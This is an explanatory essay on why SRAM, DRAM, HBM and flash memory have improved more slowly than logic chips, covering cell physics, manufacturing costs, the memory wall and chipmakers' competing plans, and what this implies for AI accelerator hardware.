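# Why memory chips have improved more slowly than logic chips, and what that means for AI hardware

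## Logic, the main kinds of memory and the cost of a bit

Logic chips add, multiply and compare numbers, and memory chips hold the numbers between operations. For decades manufacturers improved both by printing smaller circuits on silicon, and memory easily kept up with logic. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s a new generation of DRAM, the main memory of computers, arrived about every three years and stored four times as many bits as the one before. Memory has since fallen behind. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put recent gains in logic density at 30 to 40% every two years, while DRAM density now takes about ten years to double. Hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) uses a lot of both, so slower progress in memory may limit the whole machine.

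### Logic, SRAM, DRAM, HBM and flash

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors into a circuit that computes a simple function of its inputs, and many such circuits into a multiplier. An AI accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units, has thousands of multipliers and adders side by side, because running a neural network mostly involves multiplying its weights (the numbers set by training) by the data passing through it.

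The multipliers need the numbers they are using stored nearby, in SRAM (static random-access memory). An SRAM cell holds one bit in a small loop of ordinary transistors, usually six, for as long as the power stays on. Manufacturers can therefore build SRAM on the logic chip, and it responds faster than any other memory in the machine. Patel and colleagues estimate that a byte of SRAM costs at least a hundred times as much as a byte of DRAM, so designers use it sparingly. An Nvidia H100 has 29 MB of SRAM as working memory for its compute units, not counting caches, according to *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026). The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, take up about 405 GB at one byte each, about fourteen thousand times as much as that working memory. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without outside memory by filling very large chips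 with SRAM. Language models soon became too large for those chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which is accessed through a single transistor. One transistor and one capacitor take much less room than the six transistors of an SRAM cell, so DRAM is denser and cheaper. However, the charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite its cells as often as every 32 milliseconds. DRAM is built on its own chips and comes in several types, including DDR5 for servers and LPDDR5 for phones and laptops. These types have similar cells but different surrounding circuits.

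High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a different package. The manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or more DRAM chips and runs vertical wires through them, and the stack sits right beside the processor in the same package. The short distance makes a very wide connection practical, with 1,024 data lines per stack in the generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, which arrived in 2026. This increases bandwidth, the number of bytes a memory delivers per second, but hardly increases capacity, the number it holds. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a 64 GB module of DDR5 delivers 51 GB per second, while one 48 GB stack of HBM4 delivers 1,638 GB per second, 32 times as much. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM. It normally holds a model's weights while the model runs.

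NAND flash traps charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays without power. It is denser and cheaper than DRAM, and it serves as storage, holding a model's weights until a server loads them. It isn't used as an accelerator's working memory because its cells wear out after about 10,000 to 100,000 write cycles and reading is slow. Saxena and colleagues studied a proposed product that stacks flash the way HBM stacks DRAM. Its bandwidth would match HBM's, but a request would take about 20 microseconds, compared with 1 microsecond for HBM, and each read would return a whole 4 KB page. In their simulations, fetching weights from this flash on demand slowed a language model by up to 12.8 times, while fetching pages ahead of need, with hardware they designed for the purpose, reached about 92% of the speed of a hypothetical flash as fast as HBM.

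| Memory | Place | Capacity of one unit | Bandwidth of one unit | Read latency | Expense per byte, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | On the logic chip | 29 MB (working memory of one H100) | Highest | Shortest | 100 times DRAM or more |
| HBM4 | In the accelerator's package | 48 GB (stack) | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 ns | 3 times DDR5 or more, for HBM in general |
| DDR5 DRAM | On the server's circuit board | 64 GB (module) | 51 GB/s | 10–100 ns | The yardstick |
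| NAND flash | Storage drive | 4,096 GB (card) | 4 GB/s | Tens of thousands of ns | Lowest |

The table's figures for HBM4, DDR5 and flash come from Ma and Patterson, who call them ballpark values, and the cost figures come from Patel and colleagues. Ma and Patterson's latency for HBM is far below the 1 microsecond given by Saxena and colleagues, who time the full round trip between the compute unit and the memory.

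### What a bit costs

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut up. What they pay for is the processing of area, and this gives Flamm a simple identity:

cost per element = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (silicon area ÷ element)

An element is a transistor on a logic chip or a bit on a memory chip. "Good" silicon is the part of the wafer that yields working chips, so a process with many defects has a high cost per area of good silicon even if the wafer is cheap.

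The identity explains why chips got cheaper so steadily. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as 3 nm logic (the name no longer gives a physical size). Up to the mid-1990s, each new node cut the smallest printable dimension by 30%, which halved the area of every element, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half. The processing cost per area stayed nearly flat, so the cost per element also halved at each node. With a new node every three years, that is a fall of 21% a year. From the mid-1990s until 2014, nodes arrived every two years, and the same halving gives a fall of almost 30% a year.

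Shrinking an element makes it cheaper only if the processing cost per area doesn't rise too much. If a new node shrinks the area per element by a fraction s and raises the processing cost per area by a fraction w, the cost per element is (1 + w)(1 − s) times the old cost, which is lower only if w is less than s ÷ (1 − s). For a node that halves the area, the limit is 100%. A wafer that costs 40% more still leaves each element at 70% of its old cost, and a wafer that costs twice as much cancels the saving. For a node that shrinks the area by only 10%, a rise of about 11% cancels it. When shrinking is slow, the saving is therefore small, and an ordinary increase in wafer cost can cancel it.

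Wafer costs rose even in the good years, by 5.5% a year per square centimetre between 1983 and 1998, according to Flamm. A growing share of working chips offset part of this increase. The industry also moved occasionally to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each manufacturing step over more area. The latest such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Manufacturers had planned 450 mm wafers for about 2012, but none had introduced them by 2020.

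Flamm points out that the identity also omits assembly, packaging and testing. This matters little for ordinary chips, since fabrication makes up most of their cost, but it matters a lot for HBM. Aligning eight or more chips with thousands of connections each is difficult, and a failure late in the process wastes good silicon. HBM also uses more area per bit because the vertical wires take up so much room that, according to Patel and colleagues, an HBM chip is twice the size of a standard DRAM chip of equal capacity.

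The selling price of memory can differ from the cost of making it for years. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by a chip analyst who writes as mkwsemiconductors, put the cost of making HBM3 at about four times that of DDR5 and its price at about six times. When ordinary DRAM later ran short, its price rose. *Memory’s $200B Inflection*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, has conventional DRAM approaching $1.20 to $1.30 per gigabit, or roughly $10 per gigabyte, which is close to the price of HBM3E. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports a calculation by the market researcher TrendForce that a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of server DDR5 in the first quarter of 2026. This happened because buyers were bidding for scarce DDR5, not because HBM had become as easy to make. The HBM figures in such comparisons are uncertain because HBM sells on confidential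 contracts, and Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a public dataset, has to rely on analysts' estimates for them.

### The memory wall

The memory wall is the widening gap between how fast processors compute and how fast memory can supply them with data. The term comes from Wulf and McKee's short 1995 note, *Hitting the Memory Wall*. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the concern to a 1990 study by John Ousterhout, who found memory bandwidth falling behind processor speed.

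Wulf and McKee started from the cache, a small SRAM that keeps recently used data near the processor. If a request finds its data in the cache with probability *p*, the average time for a memory access is

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of DRAM. They set t_c to one processor cycle and noted that at least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average access takes more than five cycles, the processor spends its time waiting, and a faster one finishes no sooner. They then assumed a cache that misses only 1% of the time and a DRAM four times slower than the cache, with processors improving by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. The average access came to 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. A better cache would only postpone the date, because the ratio t_m/t_c grows exponentially and any fixed miss rate, however small,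 eventually loses to it. They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of an end to progress in computer speed.

The fixed miss rate is the weak point. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl of TU Wien argues that even a perfect cache must miss the first time a program touches a piece of data, but the number of such misses depends on how much memory the program uses and hardly at all on how long it runs. A program that works for hours on a modest amount of data incurs these misses once and then runs from the cache. Ertl accepts that the gap in speed is real but denies that it must limit every program.

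Ertl's argument is stronger for ordinary software, but language models are different. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a conventional model reads all of its weights. The weights are far larger than any cache, so none of them are still there when the model needs them for the next token. Cache misses therefore grow in proportion to the work, which Wulf and McKee assumed and Ertl called absurd for programs in general. Gholami and colleagues use the term "memory wall" more broadly than Wulf and McKee did, to cover capacity and traffic between chips as well as the speed of a single access.

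### Three senses of "binding"

An input is a binding constraint if improving it would raise output while improving the others would not. People who call memory the bottleneck of AI may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The binding constraint on a running program is the resource it waits for. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks can read about 13,100 GB per second, so one pass through a model with 70 GB of weights takes at least 5.3 milliseconds. Each token needs one pass, so a single user gets at most about 190 tokens per second, however fast the multipliers are. Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs per byte it loads. Memory is the constraint when that number is lower than the operations per second the chip can perform divided by the bytes per second its memory can deliver, and logic is the constraint when it is higher.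 The constraint can change within a single request. Reading the user's prompt is usually limited by logic, because the accelerator processes the prompt in parallel and does a lot of arithmetic per byte. Writing the reply token by token is limited by memory. Serving many users in the same pass shifts the balance back towards logic, because the accelerator reads the weights only once for all of them.

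The binding constraint on supply in a given year is the component that limits how many accelerators companies can build. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and more than 90% of its advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. More logic chips would have produced few extra accelerators that year, but Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

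The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026), relays reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its coming Rubin Ultra GPU. The same supply of DRAM chips would then be enough for 50% more GPUs, but programs would have a third less memory on each one.

In the long run, the binding constraint is the technology whose rate of improvement sets the pace of hardware over a decade or more. Wulf and McKee's exponentials concern this kind of constraint. A shortage is little evidence of one, because new factories can end a shortage without changing the rate of improvement. Much depends on whether designers can use less of the slow technology. Gholami and colleagues describe an example from training, where a program can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which cuts memory use by up to five times but requires about 20%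 more arithmetic. If such exchanges continue to require little extra arithmetic, memory can lag for a long time without setting the pace.

The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the memory wall the "defining constraint" and cites as evidence both the slow delivery of data to running models and shortages of HBM and packaging. Both observations may be correct, but they describe different problems that are easy to confuse. More factories would relieve the shortages but would not make any single chip read its memory faster.

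Long-run progress matters more if chips help to design their successors. The hardware feedback loop is a proposed cycle in which AI does research that leads to better chips, and those chips run more or better AI, which does more chip research. Flamm describes an older, weaker form, in which cheaper computers lowered the cost of the modelling and engineering behind the next generation of chips.

The split between memory and logic raises the question of whether memory binds AI hardware, which needs a separate answer for each of the three senses. It also raises the question of whether research on memory yields less than research on logic. Economists measure this yield with a returns parameter, r, the number of doublings of technological output per doubling of research input. If twice the research doubles the bits that a dollar buys, r is 1; if the same gain takes four times the research, r is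 one half. An answer to one question does not settle the other. Memory could bind in this year's supply because manufacturers built too few factories, even if research on it were as productive as research on logic. Research on memory could also have low returns for decades without memory binding in long-run progress, if designers kept finding ways to use less of it.

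## Why logic transistors, SRAM cells and DRAM cells shrink at different rates

A chipmaker can fit more on a square millimetre of silicon by printing finer lines or by rearranging the parts of each element to take up less area. Finer printing has become slow and expensive for every kind of chip. Logic has kept improving largely because its designers can still rearrange the parts in several ways. Few of these rearrangements work for SRAM cells, and DRAM cells depend on a capacitor that logic doesn't need.

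### The routes still open to logic

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, blocks that each perform a simple function such as AND or NOT. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Its height depends on how much room the transistors need and how many parallel wires, called tracks, cross it. Cutting the height from 7.5 tracks to 6 makes a cell 20% smaller. If the gate pitch also shrinks by 10%, the cell ends up at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of its old area. That raises density by 39%, near the top of the range that Patel and colleagues give for logic's density gain every two years.

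A shorter cell leaves less room for its transistors, and a narrow transistor carries less current. Manufacturers have got around this by building upwards. In a fin transistor, the channel (the strip of silicon that carries the current) stands upright with the gate on three sides, so most of its width is vertical. A nanosheet transistor stacks several thin horizontal channels and wraps the gate around each one, so it carries more current in the same area. Designers can also choose the width of a sheet freely, whereas they can widen a fin transistor only by adding whole fins. Samsung was the first to make nanosheet transistors, according to 大原 (2026) in *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功*, but low yields (the share of chips that work) left that process with hardly any customers. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, adopted nanosheets at 2 nm.

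Manufacturers can also shrink a logic cell by moving its power lines. These lines usually run above the transistors, where they take up tracks that signal wires could use. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer flips the wafer, thins it from behind and builds the power lines underneath the transistors. Signal wires can then use the freed tracks, and the cell can be shorter. Intel introduced backside power with its 18A process.

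The complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which is further off, stacks the n-type and p-type transistors that now lie side by side in a standard cell. 大原 reports that the stacked pair is much taller and much narrower than the side-by-side pair, though still slightly more than half as wide. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a chip conference, Samsung showed CFETs with a gate pitch of 42 nm, down from 48 nm in its 2024 prototype. These were single transistors, and products are years away. Samsung reportedly plans to start production of its 1.4 nm process, the generation before CFETs, only in 2029.

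Each of these changes can happen only once, because a cell has a limited number of tracks to remove. But there are several such changes, and their gains multiply.

### What holds SRAM back

SRAM uses the same transistors as logic but no longer shrinks at the same pace. According to Gopi Ranganathan of the design-software company Cadence, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, SRAM cell density increased by 50 to 100% per node from 65 nm to 5 nm, but increases by less than 15% for processes at 2 nm and below. If density increases by 15% and the wafer also costs 15% more, the cost per bit stays the same.

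The loop in an SRAM cell consists of two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the loop stays in one of two states. Each inverter has a pull-up transistor, which connects its output to the power supply, and a pull-down transistor, which connects its output to ground. Two access transistors link the loop to a pair of wires called bitlines.

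The access transistors in an SRAM cell must be weak enough to read the stored bit without flipping it, but strong enough to write a new one. To read, the chip charges both bitlines and switches the access transistors on. The side of the cell that holds a 0 drains its bitline through the access transistor and the pull-down, and while this current flows, the voltage on that side rises a little. If it rises too far, the other inverter flips and the cell loses its bit, so the access transistor has to be weaker than the pull-down. To write, the chip grounds one bitline, and the access transistor has to be stronger than the pull-up to bring down the voltage that the pull-up is holding high.

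Small transistors make this balance hard to keep because their threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, differs randomly between neighbours. The spread grows roughly as one over the square root of the gate's area, so halving the area widens it by about 40%. In logic, a signal passes through a chain of gates, where fast and slow ones partly cancel out, but each SRAM cell has to work on its own. The 29 MB of working memory in an Nvidia H100 contains about 230 million cells, so for fewer than one of them to fail on average, the safety margin has to cover almost six standard deviations. Samsung built an experimental SRAM from CFETs in 2025 with a read margin of 180 mV, according to 大原. The spread must stay below 30 mV for six standard deviations to fit within that margin. Spare rows and error correction relax the requirement, but they also use area.

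An SRAM cell's margin shrinks as the supply voltage falls. The minimum voltage of an SRAM block is the lowest at which its worst cell works, and larger transistors lower it. Designers therefore have to choose between a small cell and a low voltage, which saves power in the rest of the chip. They can also add assist circuits, which briefly change the voltage on particular wires during a read or write, but these take up space beside the cells. Andre Bonnardot of Arteris, which sells on-chip interconnect designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that supply voltages have hardly fallen in recent nodes, and that SRAM speed has levelled off because wire resistance and bitline capacitance have increased.

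Most of the methods that shrink logic therefore do little to shrink SRAM. The densest SRAM cells in fin processes already use one fin per transistor, so designers have no fins left to remove. Backside power frees wiring tracks, but transistors and their contacts take up most of an SRAM cell. According to Ranganathan, manufacturers can no longer shrink the narrow devices, gate contacts and lowest wiring layers with good yields. CFETs are the exception, because stacking the transistors would also shrink SRAM cells.

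SRAM blocks became somewhat denser at the 2 nm generation, but Rahul Thukral of Synopsys, which sells SRAM designs, says that much of the saving in area comes from the logic around the cells, which selects rows and moves data. He expects nanosheets to shrink the cell itself in later nodes, because they leak less and let designers set each transistor's width. Savings from the surrounding logic diminish quickly. Suppose cells fill 70% of a memory block and the other circuits fill 30%. If a new node halves those circuits and leaves the cells alone, the block shrinks to 85% of its old area and density rises by 18%. Halving them again adds only 10%.

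These accounts agree, but they are opinions given in interviews by companies that sell memory designs and tools, not measurements. Semiconductor Engineering found it hard to get data to test TSMC's claim of better SRAM at 2 nm, and it notes that actual results have fallen short of early published ones before. For now, designers of expensive processors can keep a small amount of SRAM on the newest node and put the rest on a separate chip made with an older, cheaper process, but packaging and heat make this too costly for most products.

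### Reading a DRAM cell

A DRAM cell has the opposite problem from an SRAM cell. It is very small, about 6 units of area on the scale where an SRAM cell takes about 120, but it has no inverters to drive a wire, only a little stored charge. The chip arranges its cells in a grid, with a wordline along each row and a bitline along each column. Patel and colleagues describe a read that goes roughly as follows:

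1. The chip brings the bitline, and a neighbouring bitline that it is not using, to the same voltage, halfway between the levels for 0 and 1.
2. It raises the voltage on one wordline, which switches on the transistors in that row and connects each capacitor to its bitline.
3. Charge flows between capacitor and bitline until their voltages are equal. The bitline rises slightly if the cell held a 1 and falls slightly if it held a 0.
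4. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares it with the idle neighbour and drives the difference up to a full 0 or 1.
5. The amplified voltage flows back into the cell, which restores the charge that the read removed. The chip then switches the wordline off.

Sharing the charge changes the bitline's voltage by

ΔV = (V_cell − V_bitline) × C_cell ÷ (C_cell + C_bitline)

where C is capacitance, the charge a conductor holds per volt. A modern cell has a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads (fF) and holds about 40,000 electrons when fresh, which corresponds to roughly 1 V. The bitline can have more than 30 fF, because it is long and every cell in the column hangs on it. With 6.5 fF at 1.0 V and a bitline of 30 fF held at 0.5 V, the signal is 0.5 × 6.5 ÷ 36.5 = 0.089 V, or 89 mV. A stored 0 moves the bitline by the same amount in the other direction.

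| Cell capacitance | Cell voltage when read | Bitline capacitance | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 fF | 1.0 V | 30 fF | 89 mV |
| 5 fF | 1.0 V | 30 fF | 71 mV |
| 3.25 fF | 1.0 V | 30 fF | 49 mV |
| 6.5 fF | 0.75 V | 30 fF | 45 mV |
| 6.5 fF | 1.0 V | 15 fF | 151 mV |

Halving the capacitance of a cell cuts its signal by almost half. Leakage reduces the signal disproportionately because only the voltage above 0.5 V contributes to it, so a cell that has lost a quarter of its charge gives half the signal. Shortening the bitline strengthens the signal a lot, but halving its length doubles the number of rows of sense amplifiers, which take area away from the cells.

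### Capacitors, sense amplifiers and leakage

To maintain the signal, manufacturers have had to keep the capacitance almost constant as the cell shrank, which they did by making the capacitor taller. It is now a column about 1,000 nm high and a few tens of nanometres wide, a height-to-width ratio approaching 100:1. Capacitance depends on the area of the column's wall, which is proportional to width times height. If the area of the cell halves, the column's width falls to 0.7 of its old value, so the height has to grow by a factor of 1.4 to compensate, and the ratio doubles to nearly 200:1.

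The manufacturer makes these columns by etching deep holes and coating their walls with several defect-free layers, each a few nanometres thick. A deeper hole needs a thicker protective mask, which needs a thicker layer of light-sensitive resist, and thick resist is harder to pattern finely. The holes must also stay straight and land exactly on the transistors below. The coatings can't get much thinner either. Thinning the insulator would increase the capacitance, but it would also steeply increase the leakage current.

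Finer printing does not solve this. Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three largest DRAM makers, adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints smaller features in a single step, but Patel and colleagues found that it did not significantly raise the density of their chips. Micron, the third, did not use EUV until its current 1-gamma process and remained competitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*.

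The sense amplifiers have to shrink as well, since they must fit the spacing of the bitlines. A sense amplifier is essentially a pair of inverters in a loop, like an SRAM cell, so random differences between its transistors also bias it towards 0 or 1 before any signal arrives. A chip has millions of sense amplifiers, so the signal has to be at least about five times the standard deviation of this mismatch. An 89 mV signal therefore allows a standard deviation of up to 18 mV, and a 45 mV signal allows only 9 mV. Smaller capacitors require better-matched amplifiers, while smaller transistors make the matching worse.

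Leakage uses up part of the signal before the read begins. A cell with 40,000 electrons loses about a quarter of them in the 32 milliseconds that can pass between refreshes if one electron escapes every 3 microseconds. Keeping leakage that low requires an access transistor with a long channel, which is hard to fit into a small cell. The chip could refresh more often, but refreshing can already use more than 10% of a DRAM chip's power, and a row can't serve requests while the chip refreshes it.

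### 4F² cells and vertical transistors

DRAM engineers express cell size in terms of F, the width of the narrowest line or gap the process can print. Today's cells measure 3F by 2F, or 6F², down from 8F² in the previous layout. Patel and colleagues date the 6F² layout to 2007, while ETNews' *'4F²' 두고 갈라진 한·미·중 D램 삼국지… 정공법이냐 우회로냐* (2026) puts it in the early 2010s. The smallest possible flat cell is 4F², because it needs one line and one gap in each direction.

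At the same feature size F, a 4F² cell takes a third less area than a 6F² cell, so 50% more cells fit in the same space. To get that gain with a 6F² cell, a maker would have to reduce F from 12 nm to 9.8 nm. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026) reports that the Korean trade publication The Elec expects a gain of 30 to 50% in practice.

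A 4F² cell uses an upright, vertical-channel transistor because a conventional transistor lies flat and doesn't fit. The bitline connects at the bottom, the capacitor sits on top, and the wordline surrounds the channel between them. Because the channel runs vertically, it can be long enough to control leakage without covering more area.

Building it usually involves joining two wafers. In a process Samsung has described, the manufacturer makes the transistors with the bitlines on top, then turns the wafer over and bonds it to a support wafer, which buries the bitlines. It then thins the exposed side and builds the capacitors there. Samsung has since made the cells on one wafer and the surrounding circuits, including the sense amplifiers, on another. Its 16-gigabit test chip, presented in February 2026, places the cells on top of those circuits. Samsung claims this yields over 20% more chips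 per wafer at the same design rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company's first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. Samsung is also replacing the silicon in the channel with indium gallium zinc oxide, which leaks less.

DRAM makers disagree about whether any of this is worthwhile. In October 2026, Micron rejected 4F² after two decades of research. Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM after two decades* reports that Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, argued that "capacitor pitch", the spacing of the capacitors, sets the density of DRAM whatever lies underneath. The geometry supports part of this argument. Fitting 50% more capacitors into the same area in the same pattern requires placing them 18% closer together, and a column that is 18% narrower but no taller has at least 18% less capacitance. In the example above, the cell's capacitance falls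 to 5.3 fF and the signal to 75 mV.

CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, replied that one has to consider the layout of the whole read and write circuit, according to *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026). This is reasonable, because if the sense amplifiers sit underneath the cells, adding more of them takes up little cell area, so bitlines can be shorter and a smaller capacitor still gives a readable signal. But it doesn't help with etching narrower columns or stopping them from leaning against each other. Micron also plans to bond wafers, starting with its 1-epsilon process, so the dispute is more about the vertical transistor than about separating cells from circuits.

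Each company's position also fits its circumstances. Export restrictions prevent CXMT from buying EUV machines, which gives it a stronger reason to change the layout. Micron expects its next conventional node, 1-delta, to be roughly 25% denser than 1-gamma, which is about the gain 4F² might give in practice. Two such steps would raise density by about 56%, slightly more than the theoretical maximum gain from 4F².

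| Maker | Plans for 6F² cells | Plans for 4F² cells |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1d node, first volume production by the end of 2027 | Working chip in March 2026; reported target of 2028 now in doubt |
| SK hynix | Will use them as far as possible | In development for nodes below 10 nm; no production date |
| Micron | 1-delta in the second half of 2027, then several more nodes | Rejected |
| CXMT | Fifth-generation process in mass production | Customer samples due by the end of 2026; no date for volume production |

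Samsung's date for introducing vertical transistors slipped from 2027 in its October 2024 roadmap, according to KED Global's *Samsung to unveil 400-layer bonding vertical NAND for AI servers by 2026*, to 2028 in April 2026 reporting. Later Korean reports, relayed by Tom's Hardware, say the company has made the vertical-transistor version a separate project with no timeline. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix diverge on cell design for sub-10nm DRAM in 2028*, still has both Korean companies going below 10 nm in 2028, with different cell structures, so Samsung may initially use conventional cells at that node. The table's date for Samsung's 1d node, the last of the 10 nm class, comes from Tsai (2026), in *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027*.

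Making the circuits on a separate wafer requires a logic process, and SK hynix has no logic line for 300 mm wafers, so it would have to build one or pay another manufacturer, according to TrendForce. In late October, the company told investors that the best strategy for now was to get the most out of platforms with proven costs and yields.

CXMT could be first to sell a 4F² product. The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026) reports that shares in Samsung fell 7% and those in SK hynix 10% after CXMT announced a server memory module for the end of 2026. On 30 October CXMT said that engineering samples had met their main performance targets. It has given no yields, and Korean reports suggest that its first products may use 4F² only in part. Selling a product would show that the cell works but would be weak evidence that it is cheaper, since a Chinese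 company without access to EUV may accept costs that Micron would not.

### 3D DRAM

All these plans keep a single layer of cells. 3D DRAM would stack many layers, so density could grow without narrower columns, as it did in flash memory. Companies sometimes also call chips with vertical transistors "3D", which Patel and colleagues call misleading because those chips still have only one layer of capacitors.

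In the designs that most makers have studied, the transistor and capacitor lie on their sides. The manufacturer deposits alternating layers of silicon and a second material, cuts the stack into strips and forms the cells in all the layers at once. The capacitor no longer has to be tall, but lying flat it covers more of the chip's area. A capacitor 1,000 nm long in a strip 36 nm wide covers 36,000 nm², while an entire 6F² cell covers 864 nm² when F is 12 nm, so a chip with such capacitors would need about 42 layers to match today's density. Engineers can reduce this number by making the capacitor shorter and fatter, but each layer then has to be thicker, which makes the stack harder to etch.

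Beyond that break-even point, each extra layer adds bits without smaller features, but it also requires more deposition and etching. Some critics of SK hynix's plans warn that more layers may raise costs. According to TrendForce, SK hynix responds that continued innovation will keep scaling viable.

ETNews expects 3D DRAM around 2030. Samsung reportedly plans it for its 10d node, after three generations of 4F² cells. Micron is developing two generations but has given no dates, layer counts or density targets, and says it will switch when 3D DRAM is competitive on cost and performance.

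### Physical limits or limits of one design

DeBoer said about 4F² that "it is physics", and that DRAM in general is nearing atomic limits. This has some basis, since a line 12 nm wide is only about 22 repeats of the silicon crystal across, and insulators a few nanometres thick leak because electrons tunnel through them. But DeBoer did not name the specific limits that would stop 4F², and Micron has a commercial interest in the answer.

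The signal a chip needs today is much larger than the minimum that physics allows. Heat makes the charge on any capacitor fluctuate. For 6.5 fF at room temperature, this noise is about 0.8 mV, less than a hundredth of the 89 mV signal. Most of the signal compensates for mismatched amplifiers, leakage and interference between neighbouring wires. Engineers can reduce all of these, for example by using other channel materials or shorter bitlines.

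The strongest physical constraint applies to DRAM built as a single layer of cells, each with one upright capacitor. Shrinking these cells leaves less area for each capacitor, and the taller capacitors that used to make up for this are becoming too hard to etch. Laying the capacitors on their sides and stacking them in layers removes that conflict. SRAM's limits also come from a particular design, a six-transistor cell that has to balance reading and writing, and CFETs could shrink that cell without changing the balance.

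The slowdown looks more like particular cell designs reaching their limits than a final limit on storing bits. But a replacement has to be cheaper per bit as well as technically feasible. The 4F² cell could raise density once, by at most 50%, without changing how fast F shrinks afterwards. 3D DRAM could change the long-run rate of improvement, but no maker has published the costs that would show whether it will.

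### What engineering analysis can predict

This kind of analysis is useful for finding the limits of scaling. It shows that a flat cell can't go below 4F², that savings in the circuits around an SRAM cell soon run out, and that a smaller capacitor needs better amplifiers or shorter bitlines. It also explains why logic should shrink faster than SRAM and DRAM over the next few nodes. It is much less useful for predicting cost, because the yield of a new process depends on thousands of manufacturing details that companies learn only by making chips. For example, Samsung has changed its dates for vertical transistors, and CXMT hasn't disclosed its yields.

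Inventions are even harder to predict. Robert Dennard of IBM invented the cell with one transistor and one capacitor in 1967, but its signal was too weak for the circuits of the time to read, so Intel's early DRAM used three transistors per cell. In 1971 Karl Stein of Siemens designed a sense amplifier that could have solved this problem, but the industry ignored it. Robert Proebsting of the American chipmaker Mostek later reinvented it, and by 1977 Mostek's 16-kilobit chip, which combined Dennard's cell with a sense amplifier, led the market. Patel and colleagues note that the basic design of DRAM has hardly changed since.

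## Stacking instead of shrinking: 3D flash and high-bandwidth memory

Flash memory stopped shrinking sideways around 2013, when its narrowest lines were about 15 nm wide. Manufacturers then began stacking cells vertically within a chip, which DRAM makers can't yet do at a competitive cost, and flash density kept growing. HBM is also stacked, but it is made of finished DRAM chips placed on top of one another. Adding layers to a flash chip lowers the cost per bit, up to a point, but adding layers to an HBM stack does not, because each one is another whole chip.

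### How 3D flash adds layers

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer, usually of silicon nitride, between its gate and its channel. Electrons trapped in that layer raise the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the cell by testing that voltage. In flat flash, strings of these cells ran across the surface of the chip. As the cells shrank, they interfered with one another and became unreliable, according to the Belgian research institute imec. Stacking flat layers one at a time would have cost too much, because each layer would have needed its own full set of process steps.

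In 3D flash, the strings of cells run vertically. The manufacturer deposits hundreds of alternating films of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride, prints a pattern of holes on top and etches them down through the films. It then lines each hole with a charge-trapping layer and a channel, and replaces the nitride films with metal, which forms the wordlines. Each place where a hole passes through a wordline is a cell. A single lithography step can therefore pattern hundreds of layers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *NAND Flash Targets 1,000 Layers*.

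A simple model shows why this makes bits cheaper. Suppose the steps that a wafer needs whatever its height cost F, and each layer costs a further v. With L layers, the cost per bit is proportional to

(F + v × L) ÷ L = F ÷ L + v

If F is 100 times v, a chip with 200 layers costs 25% less per bit than one with 100. Going to 400 layers saves another 17%, and going to 800 another 10%. In Flamm's identity, the step from 100 to 200 layers halves the silicon area per bit and raises the processing cost per area by 50%, well below the 100% increase that would cancel the saving. The savings shrink with each doubling, and the cost per bit can't fall below v. These numbers are only an illustration, since manufacturers don't publish F or v.

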